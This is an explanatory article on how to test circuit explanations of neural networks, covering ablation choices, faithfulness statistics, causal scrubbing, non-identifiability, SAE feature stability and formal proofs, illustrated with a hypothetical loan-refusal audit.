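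Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm and does not claim that the results refute sparse training. Drori pruned with zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, even if that meant about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. So the experiments show that a search for the smallest circuit with a low loss can select a wrong one, but they do not show that the string-closing or bracket circuits are wrong.

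### How the ablation changes the question

In the opening example, ablating a component removed its contribution. In a real model, researchers have to choose what to put in its place, and the choice can change the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined this and other choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Researchers also decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and at which token positions. They can destroy a signal or restore it, and they can intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and each had used a different combination.

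The original IOI study reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Its researchers had replaced nodes outside the circuit with their averages, and had kept the nodes inside it only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other settings:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With specific token positions, which match the original hypothesis most closely, the median was well over 100%.
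- Keeping the circuit's nodes or edges at every token position or only at specific ones also changed the score, with lower values when the test ignored positions.
- Computing the averages from more prompts raised the score steadily.

Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. If the original researchers had used one of those, they might have distrusted their circuit or added different edges to it.

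Replacement values can also carry information of their own. Miller and colleagues studied a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell below chance, to 0%, because those activations supplied the model with a wrong answer.

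A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why there may be no correct choice of ablation. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Substituting activations from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the edge out. This difference also explains why ACDC did poorly on such models when it used contrasting inputs. Conmy and colleagues had compared its circuits with a reference that was correct only for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference that fit the ablation in the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

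Zero ablation tests whether the loan circuit contains everything the model needs to produce "reject", including whatever makes the model answer with a decision at all. Replacing activations with their averages over other loan applications leaves that last part intact, so it tests whether the circuit explains why this application led to "reject" rather than "approve". Both tests are reasonable, but a circuit's score on one doesn't show how it would do on the other.

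Ablation can also use constants other than zero and the average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero has no special meaning in a model and lists optimal ablation among the alternatives. This method replaces an activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss, so no other constant would produce less measured damage.

Some findings hold under all of these choices. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a model saw examples of addition in which every sum was one too high, and learned to continue the pattern. Whether researchers zero-ablated certain heads, mean-ablated them or replaced their values with those from a specific other input, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this kind of check routine by measuring the effect of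 a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in two directions. If the effect is large in each case, it is less likely to result from the choice of ablation.

### Good on average, wrong on one prompt

Even with the method fixed, the IOI circuit's score varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, because very high and very low scores can cancel out in an average.

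The outliers are probably prompts on which the full model had almost no preference. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit's recovery is 20,000%. Dividing by a small number inflates the percentage, but the discrepancy would still matter to a loan applicant, because the model's decision was nearly a tie and the circuit shows a clear refusal. For a single close decision, the difference between the two values in logits is more informative than their ratio.

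### Testing a circuit against chance

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this purpose and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The others were the IOI and war-dates circuits in GPT-2 Small and two circuits in smaller trained models. One of those two performs induction, completing a repeated sequence such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The other predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

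Three of the tests check whether a circuit is close to ideal. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, a circuit passes if the data are consistent with

$$\left|\,P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1$$

so it should score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. This test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that was 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that was far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest could pass.

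The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining network's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, one set of scores should not help predict the other.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of the new edges. They repeat this many times to see how much removing an irrelevant edge usually changes the score. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has a similarly small effect, they count that edge as unnecessary.

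| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Python documentation | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI | failed | failed | failed |
| War dates | failed | failed | failed |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that a correct circuit can meet these standards. None of the four circuits from trained models was equivalent to its model. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the war-dates circuit, and about 20% from the IOI circuit, without reducing faithfulness.

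Shi and colleagues also used easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and war-dates circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. So the published circuits contain parts that matter for the task, even if they are incomplete or too large.

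However, the damage from removing a circuit was an unreliable measure. For IOI and war dates, patching the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt reduced agreement with the original output more than patching the entire model did. This did not happen with zero ablation. A low completeness score has the same weakness, because it also depends on how removing the circuit changes the output.

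A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no difference, but a statistically weak test often misses a real one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would do this, so they have stronger grounds for rejecting the IOI circuit than for accepting the induction circuit.

Comparing a circuit with random ones also does not account for the search that found it. The best of a million candidates will usually beat a random one, even if all of them are meaningless. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* addresses this by randomly swapping the labels within pairs of inputs and repeating the entire selection procedure. A set of heads counts as unusual only if it does better than the sets the same procedure finds with swapped labels. According to the paper, passing this test does not show that the set is minimal, unique or correctly interpreted.

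### Exchanging values that should mean the same

The tests so far check which nodes are in a circuit. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests claims about those nodes. Its method turns a description of a circuit into a list of replacements that should make no difference if the description is right.

Suppose a researcher claims that a node in the loan model represents whether the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income, and that nothing else about the node matters. Its activation should then be interchangeable with its activation on any other application above 40%. Nodes that the researcher calls irrelevant should work equally well with values from any application at all. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes every permitted replacement at once, choosing the other inputs at random. The usual score compares the loss afterwards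 with the normal loss and with the loss when the labels are shuffled:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Using values from real inputs avoids some problems of zero and mean ablation. Mean ablation may set a node to a value it never takes, and it removes variation that later parts of the network may depend on. If a backup component takes over whenever the main one is inactive, zero ablation can make the main one look unnecessary. A value from another application keeps the main component active but makes its output wrong, so the loss rises.

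Redwood Research tested descriptions of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Partial descriptions recovered 88% or 84% of the performance, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. A more detailed description permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. In a two-layer model, a simple description of induction, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats what came next, recovered only 35%. Letting the head compare three consecutive tokens, and adding several other routes, raised the figure to 86%.

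Gao and colleagues write that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence will need some variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that their circuits do not consistently pass. Early experiments replaced only the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other texts, and even this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless think that mean ablation should rarely make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. They also check that removing the circuit destroys performance. Their argument is plausible for nodes chosen at random. But pruning chooses which nodes to freeze by how well the remaining circuit performs, so it can select the rare cases in which an unusual activation helps. Drori's nonsense task shows that such cases exist with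 zero ablation, but nobody has shown how common they are with mean ablation.

Causal scrubbing also has limits. It requires a description of what each node means, so it can't test an unlabelled set of nodes as precisely as a labelled one. In its full form, it treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. It can only use inputs from the dataset, and it can't distinguish two properties that always occur together, such as religion and debt in the biased set of applications.

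A false description of a circuit can also pass the tests. Suppose a model has to guess a hidden answer, 0 or 1, with no information about it. In easy games, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard games, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy games and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns 0 points.

A description could falsely state that the model gives the right answer in hard games. When a hard game has the answer 1, scrubbing can then replace it with any game in which the model supposedly outputs 1. About half of these are easy games in which the model output 1 by chance. The scrubbed model therefore answers half the hard games correctly and averages 5 points on them. The false claim raises the score, which could hide a loss from another error in the description.

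Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it was moderately annoying to implement and made explanations look bad because, in his view, they were bad. Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results. Shlegeris now thinks that faithful explanations of realistic models are infeasible, and that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that some explanations of very small models had held up well under causal scrubbing, including one of modular arithmetic.

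### Ablating at random or to do the most damage

Another approach needs no labels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into components and tries to identify which ones matter for a given input. It requires the remaining components to reproduce the model's output no matter which unimportant ones are removed, whether all of them or only some.

The opening example fails this standard. If debt and income are the important components, there are four sets to check:

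| Components left in place | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Debt, income | 2 |
| Debt, income, religion | 6 |
| Debt, income, tone | −2 |
| All four | 2 |

Only two of the four match the model. With 30 components outside the circuit there would be about a billion sets, so checking them all is impossible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* samples them instead, and also allows partial ablation. Each unimportant component gets a mask between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves it alone, while the mask of an important component stays at 1. If $m_R$ and $m_T$ are the masks for religion and tone, the logit difference becomes

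$$2 + 4\,m_R - 4\,m_T$$

If both masks are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the result is negative in one draw out of eight, so a few dozen draws would almost certainly reveal the problem. But the researcher has to look at the error in each draw, because the two components also cancel in the average over many draws, leaving the average logit difference at 2.

In a large network, the harmful combination may be too rare for random draws to find. The adversarial version searches for it by adjusting the masks step by step in the direction that increases the error. Here it would arrive at $m_R = 0$ and $m_T = 1$, which removes religion, keeps tone and gives −2. The search takes extra computation for every circuit. It can also be too strict, because optimizing new masks for every input can fit random noise and make a faithful circuit fail. One remedy is to use a single set of masks for a whole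 batch of inputs.

Passing such a test is good evidence that the omitted components don't matter on the inputs tested. It doesn't confirm claims about what the remaining components do, and different components may matter on other inputs.

### Predictions about new inputs

The simplest strict test is to leave the model intact and compare its behaviour on new inputs with the circuit's predictions, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket circuit. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed such a test because they predicted that the full model would choose the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender.

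Each test takes only a few runs of the model, but it requires an input for which the circuit and competing circuits predict different outputs. Drori could not have distinguished the two pronoun methods by collecting more sentences with names of opposite genders. A successful prediction also supports only the part of the circuit that produced it. For example, the loan circuit based on debt and income correctly predicts that the model will still refuse the loan if the debt rises. But it wrongly predicts that deleting the sentence about religion will change nothing; without that sentence, the model would approve the loan.

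## Would a second analysis find the same circuit?

In the loan example with four components, two circuits get perfect scores. One contains only debt and income, and the other contains all four components, so its logit difference is also 2 and ablating it also leaves 0. If one team reported the first circuit and another team reported the second, they would disagree about whether religion mattered, and they couldn't tell from the scores who was right.

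Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. For example, knowing only that two numbers add up to 10 isn't enough to work out what they are. Likewise, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. More prompts can reduce noise in a measurement, but they can't distinguish two circuits that fit every prompt equally well.

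### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list their possible explanations. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 or more count as "on", and AND if only 2 counts. Each choice limits the possible readings of later neurons. The researchers found 45,543 readings that stayed consistent up to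 the output, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Different readings can describe different calculations. Both of these formulas compute XOR:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

When both inputs are 1, the two expressions in brackets are true in the first formula and false in the second. The formulas always give the same answer, but they are conflicting descriptions of the steps that produce it.

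The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for its intermediate steps. They took the value of a step from one input, inserted it into a run on another, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They tried this with two algorithms for XOR, and 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed the test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

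Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits.

The totals probably overstate the disagreement, though. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be nearly the same. Training a network to compute several gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, so a language model, which has far more tasks to fit into its neurons, may have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can make such a count for a large language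 model. The experiments show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a single explanation, but they don't show how many a loan model would have.

### How much a circuit changes when the search is repeated

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated the gradient-based search EAP-IG under different conditions and compared the resulting sets of edges, $E_1$ and $E_2$, by their Jaccard index:

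$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 |
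| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Surprisingly, resampling from the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. Resampling repeats some prompts and leaves out more than a third of the original set. Each sample therefore contains less information than a new one of the same size, which may partly explain the difference.

The method's settings could matter even more. On the war-dates task, the researchers changed how EAP-IG combines scores and which activations it substitutes. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of 10, and they shared only 3 edges. The two circuits were about equally good, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. On IOI, two circuits shared only one edge, but their outputs differed from the model's on 69% of prompts. Poor circuits can easily differ from each other, so this result is weaker evidence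 that good ones would.

Some of this variation is noise that better methods could remove. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise by correcting a flaw in EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs equal weight, as if each activation changed by the same amount each time. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation actually changes:

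$$\hat{c}_{\text{CEAP}}(v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{x_k}\big(v(x_{k+1}) - v(x_k)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the contrasting input and $x_K$ the original. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and from 4 to 5 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The logit difference rises by 4. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 2.5, while CEAP gets 4. The researchers resampled the prompts across three tasks and four models and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

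Even with CEAP, circuits varied with wording. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found higher overlap, perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase this task. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that the dominant features in SAEs and transcoders also change under paraphrase.

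An auditor who examines a single refusal avoids part of this problem, because exact patching with one prompt and one contrasting input gives the same effect for a node every time. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts by about half its average. But the auditor's circuit still depends on the choice of contrasting input, the cutoff for including a node, and sometimes chance. Drori's 100 pruning runs differed only in their random starting points, yet they produced circuits that behaved differently.

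### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many points in the brain that some passed by chance, and it did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It treats a circuit as an estimate from limited data, like the result of a poll or a clinical trial, so it argues that researchers should report how uncertain the circuit is and compare the circuit with a null hypothesis, which describes what their method would find if there were nothing to discover.

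A neural network makes such a comparison fairly easy. Researchers can replace the trained weights with random ones, run the same analysis and see how well it scores. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th of $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that score at least as well. With 20 random networks, all of which score worse, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

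The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. A random network has learned nothing, but it still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can use that information.

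For circuits, the score could be faithfulness, and researchers would repeat the whole search on each random network. Unlike a comparison with random circuits in the trained model, this takes the search into account. However, a completely random network would have no meaningful preference for "reject", so randomising one block of the loan model, which the paper also suggests, might be a more useful comparison.

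The paper calls such tests "a low bar". Both the debt-and-income circuit and the circuit with all four components might do much better than any circuit in a random network. The test would then show that neither resulted from chance alone, but not which one describes the model. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

### Feature dictionaries have the same problem

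*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described a sample of the features, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Features from a control model that received fresh noise in place of each word's usual representation scored close to chance.

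In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The automated scores did not capture this difference. A feature with a good description such as "religious affiliation" may merely reflect the words in the application, and an auditor would need to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model uses it.

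Training a second SAE on the same model can also give different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in the other and counted the pair as shared if the directions that activate the features and the directions they write both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160m, 42% were shared, and even among nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

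Many, but not all, of the unmatched features were hard to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest counterpart in another SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. An older type of SAE was more stable. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while adding more features reduced it.

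The consequences may be smaller than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Unstable features matter little individually, and together they often cover the same small set of directions, which each SAE divides up differently. This is reassuring about a model's average behaviour, but a rare feature may still matter on one application. For example, one team's attribution graph might contain a feature for religion that the other team's dictionary splits up or lacks.

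### Which disagreements matter to an auditor

Two teams may explain the same refusal differently, one in terms of neurons and the other in terms of attention heads, and both may be right. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Even then, some conflicts would not concern an auditor. If two circuits place the comparison of debt with income in different neurons, the applicant gets the same reason either way. But if only one circuit contains a route from religion to the refusal, they can't both be complete accounts of it. Teams should therefore compare what their circuits imply about the disputed reason, not just how much they overlap, because an overlap of 0.1 may be harmless and circuits with an overlap of 0.95 may still disagree about the one edge that matters.

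A second reply is that an explanation has to be useful but not unique. This works well for an engineer who wants the model to ignore religion. She can choose any circuit that lets her make that change and then test the altered model on new applications. An auditor who has to say why the model refused one applicant has less freedom, because two circuits may both predict all past decisions but imply different reasons for that refusal. Unless a test can distinguish between the circuits, the auditor would claim more than the evidence supports by giving only one of those reasons.

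Interventions can distinguish between circuits that reproduce the same decisions, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with a network of two redundant nodes. In a loan version of this example, suppose nodes A and B each switch on exactly when the applicant's debts are high, and the model refuses the loan if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces every decision, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are equally small. But if researchers switch on A for an applicant with low debts, the model refuses her, while the circuit with only B wrongly predicts approval. Switching on B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

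This is a good reason to intervene on nodes outside a proposed circuit as well as inside it. Doing so worked here because the researchers knew which two nodes to test. In a large network, the redundant routes may change from one input to another, and no one has solved the problem of finding the right interventions. Interventions also don't always leave a single explanation, since all 159 matches in the XOR network had passed a test based on them.

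Even the right circuit may show more than one reason for a decision. Suppose A responds to high debts and B to the sentence about religion, both are on for this applicant, and either is enough to cause a refusal. Then neither deleting the sentence nor lowering her debts would change the decision, because the other would still cause the refusal. An auditor could correctly report that there were two sufficient reasons for it.

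### What a second team would need

The first team to audit a refusal should state its claim narrowly enough that another team could show it to be false. "The model assessed the applicant's risk" is too vague to test, but another team can measure whether "replacing the sentence about religion with a neutral one lowers the preference for 'reject' by less than 0.1 logits." The report should include the exact model version, the full input, the two tokens compared and the original logit difference.

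A paper that reports a circuit should describe the search in enough detail for someone to repeat it: the contrasting inputs, the units, the replacement activations, the scoring method and the cutoff. If the circuit consists of SAE or transcoder features, a second team needs the same dictionary to reproduce the graph. The team should then try another dictionary, trained with a different seed, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

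Researchers should report the circuit's error in logits and for several circuit sizes. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges had a faithfulness score within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but with more edges the score was about 80 away from 1. They found that such extreme scores usually occur when the full model's preference hardly changes between the original prompt and the contrasting one, because the score is divided by that change. They suggest reporting the worst score among all larger circuits, which would keep a team from choosing a size that happens to look good.

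Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that circuits found across at least 100 resampled datasets should have an average overlap above 0.8. This test suits a claim about a whole task better than a claim about one application. For a single refusal, the team could vary the contrasting inputs, the random seeds and the data used to compute any averages, and report how often a route from religion appears. If it appeared in 30 of 100 searches, a diagram from one of the other 70 would be misleading. The team should also run the same search on randomised networks and report the result. This need not take much compute, since 20 randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

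The report should list any rival circuits that scored about as well, the interventions that ruled some of them out, and the rivals that remain. It should also include at least one prediction, recorded before the team ran the model, about an altered application. A second team with access to the model could then test that prediction, even if its own search found different neurons.

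## What can be proved about a circuit?

A second team can check a prediction only on the applications it tries, and a claim that holds on 10,000 of them may fail on the next one. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has run. Both the set and the claim have to be mathematically precise. For example, an auditor might want a proof that the model prefers "reject" on every application with the same figures as this one and a personal statement of up to 500 tokens.

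Running the model on every input in the set would be a proof, but most sets are far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 500-token texts has more than 2,300 digits. Researchers therefore calculate bounds. Suppose that on every application in the set, the debt component adds between 2.5 and 3.5 to the logit difference, and everything else together adds between −1 and 1. The logit difference is then at least 1.5 for every application in the set, so the model refuses every one.

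Such a bound may be too pessimistic, because the two worst cases may never occur on the same application. A loose bound can therefore leave a true claim unproved, though a valid proof can't establish a false one.

### Proving the accuracy of a tiny transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

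The model has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, just few enough to try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

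Because the head's output is a weighted average over the four positions, the model's answer on a varied sequence follows from its answers on simpler ones. For 17, 42, 8, 30, the proof uses sequences that keep the largest number (42) and the last number (30) and include at most one of the other two, such as 17, 42, 17, 30 and 8, 42, 8, 30. If the model answers 42 on all of these, it must also answer 42 on the original. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

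Proofs that are even shorter use more of the explanation. One treats all numbers well below the largest as a group. Another also replaces the table of attention scores with its dominant pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
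| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Dominant attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. For brute force, these are the scores for each of the 64 possible answers on every sequence. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, which supports the idea that understanding a model makes it easier to prove things about it.

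The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained part to whatever value does the most damage, rather than to zero or its average. A component that hardly affects the real model can therefore make a guarantee useless.

Worst-case error bounds can become useless after only a few matrix multiplications. In the attention scores, the dominant pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so it approximates the scores very well by itself. But the scores are a product of four matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. This made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect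 that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, which is a serious obstacle for language models with dozens of layers.

Even a weak guarantee can help in judging the explanation behind it. Among the 151 models, those whose attention scores came closer to the single dominant pattern tended to get tighter guarantees from the same kind of proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations of any model, because the guarantee reflects an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects the explanation's simplicity. But this method requires a formal definition of good performance, which is easy to give for a task like "output the largest number" but not for one like "refuse applicants who would default."

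### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

An accuracy guarantee applies to the whole model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved instead that a circuit agrees with its model. They used verification software that takes a network and a region of inputs and checks whether any input in the region violates a given condition. They placed the full model and the circuit side by side, gave both the same input, and bounded the difference between their outputs.

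Their models are four small vision networks. Three classify images, and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft. Let $f_M(z)$ be the full model's output on image $z$ (the score for the correct class, or the estimated control value), and $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the nodes outside the circuit have the fixed activations $\alpha$. A circuit has input robustness if

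$$\big|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_M(z)\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

The region $Z$ contains every image that differs from one of the example images by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. The tolerance $\delta$ is the largest difference the researchers accept.

Patching robustness covers a range of ablations instead. For each example $x$, it requires

$$\big|f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_M(x)\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in H(Z)$$

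where $H(Z)$ contains all the activations that the omitted nodes take on inputs in $Z$. Researchers no longer have to choose between zero, the average and the value from one other input, although they still have to choose $Z$.

The loan circuit with only debt and income had perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, but it would fail this test. The full model's logit difference was 2, with religion adding 4 and tone subtracting 4. Suppose the region includes the same application without the sentence about religion. On that version, the omitted religion and tone components contribute 0 and −4. With these values, the circuit gives 3 − 1 + 0 − 4 = −2, which is 4 below the full model's 2.

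Hadad and colleagues found circuits by removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the software could certify the result. For comparison, they repeated the search but checked only the example images. The table shows their results for input robustness.

| Task | Components in the model | Size without / with proof | Robust without proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
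| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were all robust because the search rejected any removal it could not certify. The search took less than a second without proofs, but proving patching robustness took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust to patching.

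These percentages somewhat understate how well ordinary searches can do. Each uncertified search used only three images, and a circuit counted as a failure if it was off by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. A search that also tried a few hundred altered images might have done much better, though it still would have proved nothing about the images it didn't try.

The guarantee also becomes less useful as the region grows, because the certified circuit can grow to include almost the whole network, and such a circuit explains very little. For handwritten digits, making $\varepsilon$ five times larger increased the average certified circuit from 16 to 29 of the network's 31 neurons.

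### What it means for a circuit to be minimal

A circuit can satisfy both guarantees and still include irrelevant components, so Hadad and colleagues also define four levels of minimality. Here, a circuit "works" if it meets the chosen standard of faithfulness.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal stops it from working.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component has this effect.
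- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components does too.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that works.

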